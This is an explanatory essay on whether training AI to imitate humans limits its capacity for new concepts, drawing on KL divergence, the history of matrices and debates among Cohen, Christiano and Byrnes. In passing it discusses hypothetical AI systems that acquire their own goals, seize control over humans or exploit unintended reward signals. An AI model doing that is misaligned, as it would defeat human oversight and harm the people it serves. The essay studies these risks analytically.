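# Whether training AI to imitate humans limits its ability to form new concepts

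## Human imitation as a safety method, and what counts as a new concept

In imitation learning, engineers train an AI system to predict what a person would do, then have it act on the prediction. Some researchers favour this as a route to safe AI, reasoning that a machine that behaves like a person should also show a person's restraint. But one reason to want advanced AI is that it might understand things nobody yet understands, and a machine confined to human-like behaviour may never form ideas that the people it imitates lacked. People who argue about this often disagree about what counts as a new idea and have different limits in mind.

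### Policies, imitation and reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Loosely speaking, a chess player has a policy, which in one position might give a 70 per cent chance of castling and a 30 per cent chance of pushing a pawn. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

Imitation learning trains a system on a record of what some person or group, the demonstrator, did in many situations. The system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each recorded situation, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network gives slightly more probability to what the demonstrator did next. After training, the engineers freeze the weights, and the network acts by sampling actions from its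 own predictions. An imitator is a system trained only in this way. Language models start out as imitators of the people who wrote their training text.

Reinforcement learning does not need human demonstrations. The system tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Training does not compare these actions with what a person would have done, so it reinforces a strategy no person has used as readily as a familiar one, provided it scores well. This is how such systems find surprising moves in games, and also ways of scoring that their designers did not want.

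To argue about staying close to human behaviour one needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is the KL divergence (KL for Kullback and Leibler). For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$ in a given situation it is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible actions $a$. The logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that a single action gives for $\pi$ having produced it rather than $\pi_0$. The sum averages that evidence over the actions $\pi$ takes.

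Suppose a mathematician, faced with a set of linear equations, writes out every coefficient 90 per cent of the time and replaces the whole block of coefficients by a single letter the other 10 per cent. A machine does each half the time. When the machine uses the single letter, it does something five times as likely for it as for the mathematician (0.5 against 0.1), which is $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of evidence. When it writes everything out, the evidence points the other way, $\log_2(0.5/0.9)\approx -0.85$ bits. The divergence is the average:

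$$0.5\times 2.32+0.5\times(-0.85)\approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

Ten independent choices of this kind yield about 7.4 bits of evidence on average. That much evidence would take an observer from even odds to odds of roughly 165 to 1 that the machine made the choices.

The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives 0.53 bits with the same numbers. It also treats rare actions very differently from impossible ones, which matters more here. A machine that always used the single letter would diverge from this mathematician by $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. If the mathematician used the single letter only once in a million times, the divergence would be about 20 bits. If the mathematician's probability of using it were exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. Much of the dispute about new ideas is over whether a person would produce them very rarely or never.

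Imitation training works on the divergence taken from the demonstrator's side. Write $h$ for the demonstrator's policy and $q$ for the imitator's. The average penalty under the standard training objective is then

$$-\sum_a h(a)\log_2 q(a)=H(h)+D(h\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(h)$ is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, which training cannot change. Only the divergence can shrink, and it reaches zero when $q$ matches $h$ exactly. A finite record leaves a gap, though. In ten thousand examples, an action that the demonstrator would take once in a million looks just like an action that the demonstrator would never take. What the imitator does about such actions depends on how it generalises.

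### The case that imitation is safe

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the simplest design, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. To clarify what it means for a person to be in the machine's situation, Christiano imagined the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the machine's format. The design is attractive because the copycat never does anything its user would not do. It will not try to take over the world unless the user would, and this argument requires no theory of machine motivation. Christiano nonetheless judged the plan seriously flawed, since a robot that cannot stack blocks quite as a person does may match the person most closely by copying the person's failures.

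*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the argument about catastrophe explicit. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A machine that did both would be, on each count, "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and anyone could tell it apart from one. An advanced imitator, by contrast, is by assumption good at imitating. Training pushes it only towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target.

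Most of their paper answers six arguments to the contrary, several of which involve some part of the imitator acquiring goals of its own. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that predicting a person who is working out how to reach a goal requires the imitator to be able to do the same, and that this ability will lead it to find that control over humans serves almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this conflates two kinds of planning. People plan fairly well and a bit lazily. Predicting them requires a model of that kind of planning, and nobody has shown that it requires a planner that would seize every available resource. They add that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A subroutine may work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails.

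Another of the six, from David Krueger, is that an imitator might learn "achieve X" instead of "achieve X as a human would" because the first is a simpler idea. Cohen and Hutter answer that even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the world to make sure of X, so the two ideas would fit the training data differently. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen had addressed a similar worry, that an imitator might learn how people plan before it learns what they want. He replied that human-like planning for roughly human-like goals does not resemble world takeover.

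Cole Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* goes further, arguing that any AI that serves a person's values must contain a detailed model of that person and must also be motivated to do what the person wants according to that model, which is hard to arrange. A faithful imitator needs only the model, because by running it the imitator already acts on the person's values in the person's own way. Wyeth concedes that faithfulness is demanding, since the imitator must keep acting as the person would in unfamiliar circumstances and over long periods, but believes that, with care, its abilities will not extend beyond the situations in which it behaves well.

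These arguments hold that the planner inside the imitator is safe because it is about as good as a person's and no better. History gives little idea of what people would do with the means to take over the world, because no human has had them. An imitator that somehow acquired those means would have no human example to imitate. Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore most convincing for imitators whose powers stay near the human range.

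To be workable, the premise must also concern what a human *would* do in the situation at hand, rather than what humans have ever done. In 1857, no human had published an algebra of matrices. If a good imitator did only what humans had already done, it could never have a new idea, and nobody who defends imitation believes that. Asking what a human would do leaves room for invention, and it makes the safety argument depend on a judgement about human character as well as on the record of what humans have done.

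Designs that build on imitation fall into three families. A pure imitator does what it predicts a demonstrator would do. An amplified imitator becomes more capable by dividing a task among many copies, each of which behaves as a person would. A reward-trained system learns by reinforcement but is penalized, normally in proportion to the KL divergence, for straying from an imitative base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) placed all the leading language models of the time in this third family.

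### What makes a concept new

Almost any long sentence is new in the sense that nobody has written it before. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a fuzzy pink microphone that drops from a helicopter into a stadium packed with rabbits. Readers can imagine this scene for the first time without having to learn anything.

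Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also works on AI safety, defines novelty more strictly, as understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily correspond or translate to anything already in it. Such understanding may simply add to what the mind already has, as learning a new word or how to open a car door does, or it may change how the mind works throughout, as acquiring a habit of investigating boundaries in any subject does. Novelty is relative to a mind, so an idea can be new to a student but familiar to the teacher. The most interesting case for AI is an idea that is new to everyone.

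*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) gives two examples from mathematics. In the first, an outsider overhears set theorists talking about "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". The outsider can tell that they are discussing objects, properties and proofs, because they use words in the ordinary way, but cannot check the reasoning or draw the important conclusions from it. The second example is group theory, the general study of symmetry. Its precursors existed separately before anyone unified them, and the rich theory that followed would have been hard to infer from them.

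An opposing view is that all novelty is existing work recombined, plus some randomness. *Is true Novelty a Mirage?*, a short forum post, rejects this view because it would make every later art form a noisy version of cave painting. That objection is not obviously decisive. Biological evolution got from single cells to elephants through recombination and random mutation, together with selection repeated over a very long time. The post ends up close to this position, since it describes creativity as a cycle of guessing, testing the guesses, and keeping the ones that do well. Someone who thinks novelty is recombination can accept a role for selection too. An imitator can plainly recombine existing work, and it produces randomness whenever it draws an action from its predictions. It is harder to say what would do the selecting, and whether human-like judgement is good enough for the job.

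### The example of matrices and vector spaces

The nineteenth-century invention of matrices and vector spaces is a good test case, and Byrnes already bases an argument on it. A matrix is a rectangular array of numbers that mathematicians treat as a single object, which they can add, multiply and sometimes invert. A vector space is a collection of things of any kind that can be added together and scaled by numbers, subject to a few rules. Students now learn about both early in university.

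Some of the ideas behind matrices are ancient. According to MacTutor's *Matrices and determinants*, a Chinese author of the Han dynasty, writing between 200 and 100 BC, set out the coefficients of three equations about types of corn as a table on a counting board. He solved them by subtracting multiples of one column from another, as students do today with rows. Leibniz, from 1678 onwards, tried more than fifty notations for systems of coefficients. Gauss described matrix multiplication in 1801, but thought of it as composition. In 1826 Cauchy found what are now called eigenvalues, which are special numbers attached to a square array, but saw them only as facts about one kind of algebraic expression. Eisenstein came very close to the matrix concept in 1844, when he used single letters for whole substitutions and multiplied them like numbers, except that the order of the factors mattered.

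James Joseph Sylvester coined the word "matrix" in 1850. Arthur Cayley's 1858 memoir gave the first abstract definition of a matrix, with rules for adding, multiplying and inverting matrices. Higham (2007) credits Cayley with first proposing that an array of numbers has algebraic properties worth studying in their own right. McDuffie's *Vectors and Matrices* also gives Cayley a considerable claim to the modern concept, but notes that the algebraist Wedderburn saw the beginnings of the theory in an 1853 work by Hamilton.

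Was this a new concept or a convenient shorthand? Cayley, in *A Memoir on the Theory of Matrices*, introduced it modestly, as something that arises naturally from an abbreviated notation for a set of linear equations. One can always undo the abbreviation. Cayley proved, for instance, that a two-by-two matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. If $M$ has rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, then

$$M^2-(a+d)M+(ad-bc)I=0$$

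where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Translated back into ordinary numbers, this becomes four identities. The one for the top right corner reads $ab+bd-(a+d)b=0$, which a schoolchild can verify and nobody would bother to write down. The translation is exact and the point of the theorem has gone. To ask whether an array satisfies an equation, one must already think of the array as the kind of thing that can be squared. So the word "readily" carries a lot of weight in Benson-Tilsen's definition. A new concept may well be expressible in old terms. What the old terms fail to supply is the reason to look.

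Hermann Grassmann developed ideas behind vector spaces in the *Ausdehnungslehre* (theory of extension), which he wrote between the spring of 1842 and the autumn of 1843 (MacTutor, *Hermann Günter Grassmann*). It set up an algebra of elements that he deliberately left undefined, and it contained the ideas of linear independence and dimension. The book was very difficult and found little favour with mathematicians. A more readable version followed in 1862, with a long introduction defending the method against objectors (MacTutor, *Abstract linear spaces*). Giuseppe Peano gave axioms for a vector space in 1888, but according to Dorier (1995), mathematicians made real use of the axiomatic theory only after 1920.

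Both sides can find support in this history. Grassmann's main motivation was a system of coordinates that Möbius had published in 1827, and Saint-Venant and Cauchy arrived at similar systems within a decade of Grassmann's book. That looks like recombination of existing ideas. Yet people had used tables of coefficients for some two thousand years before anyone treated the table as an object with its own algebra. Able mathematicians who had Grassmann's finished book could not see what it was for, and reading it did not quickly teach them whatever he had understood.

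### Three different limits

When people say that imitation limits an AI's ability to form new concepts, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrator, the particular person or group whose behaviour was recorded. An imitator that solved problems beyond all of its demonstrators would then refute the claim, even if some other human found those problems easy. Speed complicates this slightly. Wyeth points out that a copy of a person can be run faster as technology advances. A copy that did ten years of its demonstrator's work in a week would exceed the demonstrator in an obvious sense, even if the demonstrator would eventually have had all the same thoughts.

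They may mean that an imitator cannot exceed the best that people in general could do. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument relies on a similar claim about one feat, conquering humanity. This view allows that an imitator trained on mediocre chess players might play like a strong one. It also allows an imitator to form concepts like matrices and vector spaces, since Cayley and Grassmann were human. The limit excludes only concepts that people could never reach by themselves, and it is hard to name one because we would need to have the concept first.

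They may also mean that an imitator cannot learn as humans do over years. Byrnes makes this claim, which implies that the imitator is less capable than the human it imitates. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating an ordinary person, Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of introductory category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics). On this view, they cannot imitate the change from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years on a field that does not yet exist. Byrnes limits the claim to systems that people can build in practice, and accepts that an ideal imitation learner with unlimited computing power would reproduce the learning as well.

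A hypothetical imitator of Cayley as he was in 1841, already publishing on determinants but seventeen years from writing the memoir, illustrates the difference. Given time, the system could still write the memoir under a ceiling at either the demonstrator's level or the human level, because Cayley wrote it. Byrnes's claim implies that it couldn't, and that it would go on producing competent work on determinants in the style of 1841. An imitator that outplays its demonstrators in a ten-minute game is evidence against a ceiling at the demonstrator's level, but almost no evidence about whether it could develop as a mathematician over seventeen years, as Cayley did.

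## The case that human-like choices rule out unfamiliar ideas

One argument for a limit leaves aside how people learn over the years and looks only at how often they do odd things. It concerns formalisms, meaning systems of notation with rules for using them, and it runs as follows:

1. To explore a new formalism, a thinker has to make a run of moves that look pointless in the old one.
2. People rarely make such moves.
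3. A system trained to match people makes them as rarely as people do, or more rarely.
4. So the system will seldom reach the new formalism.

If this is right, imitation gives up much of what people want from advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen, in *The voyage of novelty* (2023), describes the hope as an AI that starts from ideas humans handle easily, then acquires concepts, and eventually forms of thought, that are new to humanity. One of his examples is a set of workable designs for nanomachines, along with a way of structuring thought that produces such designs quickly. An AI that took only familiar steps might produce some of the designs, but acquiring the way of thinking seems much harder.

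### Whether the early moves look pointless

Ideas tend to be more general than their current use, which tsvibt notes is very often true in mathematics. A new idea also starts out inexplicit, so even the mind that has it cannot yet connect it with everything it is relevant to. Anyone who judges the idea by its current use will therefore undervalue it.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, in *Position*, make a similar point about AI research. In biology, exaptation occurs when a trait that evolved for one function becomes decisive for another, and Lotfi and colleagues think science advances in the same way. When a field judges all its work by one rule, in this case benchmark scores, ideas that do badly under that rule cannot survive long enough for someone to find a use for them. They are criticizing how researchers choose projects, but imitation training also applies a single rule, judging every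 move by its resemblance to what people do.

The history of matrices supports the premise only in part. Grassmann's undefined elements baffled his readers, and a colleague judging the work page by page might well have told him to stop. Cayley's steps were easier to justify. Replacing a block of coefficients with one letter immediately shortens the writing, and Eisenstein had already multiplied such letters like numbers. Both steps were useful in the old formalism before anyone had the new one.

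### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a discovery needs 20 moves in a row, and a person would make each of them half the time. The chance of completing the chain in one attempt is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. If a person would make each move only one time in ten, the chance is $10^{-20}$. Now imagine a million copies of this person, each making a thousand attempts a second. They would complete the easier chain after about a millisecond, on average, and the harder one after about 3,000 years.

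These figures treat the moves as independent, which a real thinker's moves are not. The exact formula multiplies the chance of each move given all the moves before it:

$$P=p(a_1)\,p(a_2\mid a_1)\cdots p(a_{20}\mid a_1,\dots,a_{19})$$

A long chain of odd moves can be far more likely when some people make such moves much more often than others. Suppose one mathematician in a thousand is an eccentric who makes each odd move nine times in ten, while the others make it one time in ten. The average probability of the first odd move is about 0.1, and multiplying that average by itself 20 times gives roughly $10^{-20}$. But the eccentric completes a chain of 20 with probability $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, so a mathematician picked at random completes it about once in 8,000 attempts. After four odd moves in a row, a good predictor should assign a probability of 87 per cent to the work being an eccentric's,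 and should be much more likely to make the fifth odd move than it was to make the first.

The chain is also far easier to complete if the thinker can detect progress along the way. If each move has a one in ten chance of being right, a thinker who could check each move and keep the right ones would need about ten tries per move, or 200 for all 20 moves. Even a single check at the halfway point would cut the expected number of attempts from $10^{20}$ to about $2\times10^{10}$. The argument therefore depends heavily on the moves looking pointless for a long stretch, with no sign of progress in between.

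Probably no human discovery had such a stretch. If everyone who has ever lived had made one attempt in every waking minute, the total would still fall well short of $10^{20}$, so the odds against what Grassmann and Cayley did were very unlikely to have been that long. Odds that long can apply only to ideas that people would almost certainly never reach by themselves. They support a ceiling at the human level, but give no reason to think that a good imitator could not reinvent matrices.

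People avoid steps whose point they cannot see, and they would often stop a machine from taking them. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or can refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Christiano was talking about a person approving a machine's decisions, but a faithful imitator of that person would be just as reluctant to act on an argument the person could not follow.

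### Where a real imitator loses ground

An exact copy of a person gives every move the same probability as the person does, including in the strange situations that follow a few odd moves. Every factor in the product above is then the same, so the copy is as likely as the person to complete the chain. If the person would complete it once in a million attempts, so would the copy, and the copy can make the attempts faster. For an exact copy, then, the third premise holds only in its weaker form, "as rarely". Any case for "more rarely" has to rest on how real imitators differ from exact copies.

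An imitator can differ from people on rare moves because the record contains few examples of them, and training does very little to correct errors about them. Suppose people make a certain move once in a thousand times, and the imitator gives it half that probability. The error adds only about 0.0003 bits per decision to the training penalty. Halving the probability of a move that people make half the time adds 0.21 bits, over 700 times as much. Errors about rare moves also compound in a chain. If an imitator halves the probability of each of 20 moves, it will complete the chain about a millionth as often as a person would.

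An imitator could also overestimate the probability of each move. If it doubled every probability, it would complete the chain a million times more often. But an imitator trained on too few examples is unlikely to overestimate only the useful odd moves. More plausibly, it will give some extra probability to odd moves in general, most of which are useless.

Engineers can introduce a larger loss after training, when they decide how the system picks its actions. They often make it favour its most likely predictions to reduce blunders. One way is to square all the probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. If a model has learned from a person to make the unusual one of two moves 10 per cent of the time, squaring reduces that to 1.2 per cent. The chance of 20 unusual moves in a row falls from $10^{-20}$ to about $5\times10^{-39}$. A system that always takes the most likely action will never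 make the unusual move, however many times it tries, because every attempt from the same starting point gives the same result.

Finally, somebody has to notice a success. A million attempts at the easier discovery have a 61 per cent chance of including at least one that works, but it would have to be picked out from nearly a million failures. A person who stumbles on something good can often tell, and comes back to it the next day. An exact copy could also tell, but Byrnes disputes whether it could build on the find over months and years.

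Imitation learning researchers take this last problem seriously. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that without a true reward or some other correcting signal, an imitator has no mechanism for improving on its expert. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), treats replicating the expert as the main objective and surpassing it as something certain methods add.

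The usual remedy in robotics is practice. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) points out that people learn physical skills by trying, watching the result, working out what went wrong and trying again, and that a system trained on fixed recordings of remote-controlled robots does none of this. Its system, RAX, writes programs for a robot and improves them using visual and touch feedback as the robot works.

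*ReF-HIL* (2026) combines practice with human guidance. Guidance speeds up early learning, but a permanent penalty for departing from human actions can later discourage departures that would help. *ReF-HIL* replaces this penalty with a limit on where the system can learn freely. The system uses demonstrations and live corrections to learn which actions lie near human ones, then restricts learning outside that region and lets reward alone decide within it. A move that people rarely make therefore carries no penalty for being rare if it lies within the region. In systems that keep the penalty, the penalty for making a rare move common depends on how rare the move was at first.

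When a robot practices a task, it soon becomes clear whether an attempt worked, but a new mathematical formalism may give no comparable signal for decades, as happened with Peano's axioms for vector spaces. Adding a reward helps only if someone can say reasonably soon what counts as success.

### The robot that should fail

So far the imitator has been able to make all the person's moves, if not at the right rate. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano considers a robot that cannot do what the person does. The person is training it to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block is placed. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, taking 10 seconds, but it can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

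The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so every slow success gives the robot away, while a collapsed pile could be the work of either. It is worth checking how far this depends on the measure of resemblance. Here is a robot that always fails, beside one that fails as often as the person and otherwise stacks slowly:

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% |
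|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing in a trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| Divergence from the robot's side | 4.3 bits | infinite |
| Training penalty from the person's failures | 0 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Chance that an ideal judge, shown one trial, names who did it | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The useless robot imitates the person better on three of the measures and ties on the fourth. The person's quick successes also add to the training penalty, but by the same amount for both robots, since neither can produce them. Christiano concluded that imitation in practice does not guarantee that a machine will do only what its user would do, and that users should not want such a guarantee. The machine's behavior will depend on how it approximates a goal it cannot meet.

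The same thing could happen with an idea. Suppose a mathematician usually finds a certain symmetry by drawing a picture, and occasionally gives up. A machine that cannot use pictures could find the symmetry by working through ten thousand cases. But if training compares all of the machine's work with the mathematician's, giving up is the closer imitation, because the mathematician sometimes does that and would not work through ten thousand cases. The problem disappears if training compares only the final statement, or if the machine's calculations are left out of the comparison, because the picture and the cases lead to the same statement. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that copy people's reasoning as well as their answers.

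Christiano also suggested a partial fix. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, tries to tell which of them did it. Arthur tries only to pass for Hugh, while Hugh must complete the task and otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. This would solve the block-stacking problem, because Hugh can stack slowly, which gives Arthur something it can copy.

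Arthur can learn a task this way only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and warns that it may be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. A mathematician could work through a few dozen cases by hand to show Arthur a method he can follow, but not ten thousand. Arthur cannot learn an idea this way if Hugh has no way of reaching it, and Christiano would rely on some further process of bootstrapping to get beyond the intersection.

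Some of this accommodation is unplanned. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* observes that researchers who train systems by imitation tend to demonstrate tasks that those systems can manage. This makes training go better, but the record then leaves out some of what the demonstrators could have shown.

### Whether imitation could compete

Christiano's more general answer was to fall back on maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and training the machine to score highly. Cohen objected to this in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*. He wrote that an imitator might fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or was a poor predictor, but that it would otherwise learn every human ability it was capable of learning. He called the complaint that it ought to just solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI"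 (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people across most kinds of work). Cohen agreed that more capable methods would be better if someone could establish that they were safe.

This does not fully answer the case of the blocks, because more examples will not make a robot's hands faster. It is a better answer for systems that work in text, because a person and an imitator at the same keyboard can type exactly the same things. The only gap between them is in how well the imitator predicts what the person would type, which can improve.

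Even a perfect imitator would do little for safety if nobody ran it. If another method surpasses humans, developers will have a strong reason to abandon imitation. Cohen's plan was particularly vulnerable to this. He proposed to put a group of people in a house with a computer, record what they typed in response to what it showed them, and train an AI to imitate the group. Many fast copies of this imitator might then be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The plan also required persuading every serious laboratory to stick to imitating humans, which Cohen called neither trivial nor hopeless.

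A commenter argued that dangerous, goal-pursuing systems would come before imitators. An imitator has to model people in full detail, including their biases and the memories a picture happens to stir, because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. A system that pursues a goal only has to model people as closely as the goal requires. The commenter suggested that this is why reinforcement learning reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did.

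Cohen replied that an imitator needs to predict people only in the situations they will meet, whereas a planner must also consider situations it will end up avoiding. He granted that reinforcement learning needs far less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. He thought this advantage would vanish for taking over the world, since a planner would have to model how people reason strategically and how to fool them.

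Inventing a formalism is much more like playing chess than taking over the world. It requires almost no model of other people, so by Cohen's own reasoning, imitation would be at a disadvantage. In any case, developers have moved on from pure imitation and now use reinforcement learning on models first trained to imitate humans.

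## The case that a copy of a person does not learn as the person does

An exact copy of a mathematician would keep learning for the next ten years, as the mathematician would. Byrnes explained in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026) why he doubts that imitation training can produce such a copy.

### Learning that changes the learner

He thinks the copy would lack continual learning, meaning a lasting growth of understanding while a system works. His examples are the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that taught itself Atari video games; AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself; and the human brain. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing its own weights (in the brain, roughly, the connections between nerve cells). The two programs start from random weights and get better the longer they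 run, with no expert to copy. Humanity likewise invented language and science without anyone supplying examples.

Once developers freeze a language model's weights, it can learn only through in-context learning, which uses the text in front of it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

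Byrnes thinks longer contexts and better notes will not solve the problem, as many people hope, because the problem is not a loss of information. No system of notes, he argues, would let a 15-year-old do the work of the world expert they might become after 20 years in a field. He also imagines giving Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, a database of a thousand textbooks and the job of designing a cheaper laser rangefinder. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but does not know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database.

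*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most practical work uses concepts that are already in the training text of today's models, such as the laser, while Byrnes's claim matters most for fields that nobody has invented yet.

Byrnes illustrates this with the Atari game Breakout. A deep Q network starts out playing at random and improves over a million rounds of training, while a second network learns from the record to predict the first network's next move. Engineers then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. It may well play as the first did at any stage in the record. But Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything in the record, even if it could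 keep all ten million moves in its context. The first network improved by changing its weights, and the second would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values a network computes as it processes its input.

### What an ideal predictor could do

The ideal imitator that Byrnes exempts from his claim is Solomonoff induction, a predictor with unlimited computing power that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the record. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the record.

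The deep Q network, together with its game, is itself a program, so it is among the candidates. Write $h_t$ for the learner's policy at step $t$ and $q_t$ for the ideal predictor's forecast. If the learner's program is $\ell$ bits long, the expected divergence between them, added up over any number of steps, obeys

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,D(h_t\,\|\,q_t)\le \ell$$

The predictor averages over all programs and gives the right one a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so the probability it assigns to any record is at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability the right program assigns. The evidence favoring the right program over the predictor can therefore never add up to more than $\ell$ bits.

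Suppose the learner and its game take a million bits of code, or 125 kilobytes. The predictor's average error is then at most 0.1 bits per move over ten million moves, and at most 0.001 over a billion. The bound does not depend on the learner's skill, so it holds however good the learner becomes. With a long enough record, letting the predictor act would amount to running the learner.

No real computer can consider every program. Language models use transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Training can select only from the computations a forward pass can perform under some setting of the weights, and it selects the one that best imitates the learner. If none of those computations learns as the learner does, more data will not produce one that does.

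Byrnes doubts that the set could include a full learning algorithm. He thinks searching for one would take an impractical amount of computation, because each candidate has to run for a long time before it shows what it can learn. He estimates that even ambitious searches have chosen among about 100 bits' worth of learning algorithms, or $10^{30}$ possibilities, while ten kilobytes of source code hold 80,000 bits. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training can adjust billions of weights without listing the alternatives. Networks that write good English were found this way, not by trying networks one at a time.

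The limit on serial steps is a better reason for doubt. Within a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 layer-sized steps in sequence, however long its input. Learning is also sequential, because each update starts from the weights that the last one left. A learner that updates itself a million times takes 10,000 times as many steps in a row as the network has layers.

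Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few updates. He allows that future language models might match what a sealed colony of human geniuses could do in a minute, though not in a century. But an imitator needs only the result of the learning, and some long calculations have shortcuts. For example, adding seven a million times can be replaced by one multiplication. Byrnes assumes that large-scale learning has no such shortcut, and that the only practical way to find out what a million updates produce is to make them. This seems likely, but nobody has proved it. If the learner's progress has already been recorded, an imitator can use the record as a shortcut, which may be why imitators look so capable on familiar subjects.

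### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In Byrnes's best-known illustration, engineers train a language model on text from which they have removed all linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes asks whether the model can answer tricky questions that the books do not answer, and go on to extend the subject.

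Byrnes strongly predicts that it can't. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, though models trained only on historical text make something like it feasible. He points out that the subject's concepts, such as matrices, bases, rank and eigenvectors, are explained in terms of one another. A typical textbook sentence says that a certain operation on the rows of a matrix has the same effect as multiplying by an "elementary matrix". A reader who knows none of these terms would learn only that one thing they don't understand has the same effect as another.

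A student who reads that sentence on her first day can make no more of it than the model can. A few weeks later she can learn something from it, because study has changed her brain and she has begun to grasp the ideas it is about. The model's weights are the same at the thousandth reading as at the first. For each word it writes, it has one forward pass to get from ordinary language to matrices, then to matrix multiplication, and then to eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks that the notes Cayley and Grassmann made while inventing the subject would not help it either. Even if the student could send her own finished notes back in time to herself, she would still need weeks to understand them.

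His evidence is indirect. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training text, which makes sense if models can use a concept well only after it has appeared many times in that text. Some people doing very original work reported that models reverted to familiar ideas. Models also did worse on large private programs with many interlocking parts that appear nowhere on the internet. This evidence also fits a milder view, that models learn new concepts from context, but slowly and unreliably.

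*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) is closer to the milder view. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the essay identifies this cumulative learning as the weakest point of current models. But it adds that a model can learn a field less efficiently than a mathematician and still reach new insights in it, as models had recently appeared to do.

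### Whether writing removes the limit

Models can get around the limit on serial steps by writing while they reason. Every word a model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the top layer's work can influence the next pass. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning can, in principle, carry out a chain of about a million dependent steps. *Proof idea* outlines an argument that a transformer run over many passes is equivalent to a general-purpose computer with limits on program length, running time and memory.

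Byrnes accepts that a model could imitate such a computer one step at a time, but says it could do so without understanding what the computer was working out. To extend linear algebra, the model would have to understand the subject, and he regards its own written reasoning as equivalent to more textbook material. Textbooks already explain what a matrix is as well as anyone can. If a model cannot understand that explanation during a forward pass, he sees no reason why it should do better with one it wrote itself.

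One participant in the discussion replied that a model stores the activations it computed for earlier words and can use them when processing later ones, so it does not start afresh with every word. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. As it processes that explanation, its early layers might form a rich representation of the concept and store it at the final full stop. Later passes could look this up much as they look up knowledge in the weights, leaving the upper layers free to build on it. Imitation training might even encourage this, because many human documents define a term and then use it.

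Byrnes pointed out, and the participant agreed, that when a model processes a new word, its fourth layer cannot read what its seventh layer computed for an earlier word. The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through the words the model writes. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries less than 17 bits, which is very little compared with a change to billions of weights.

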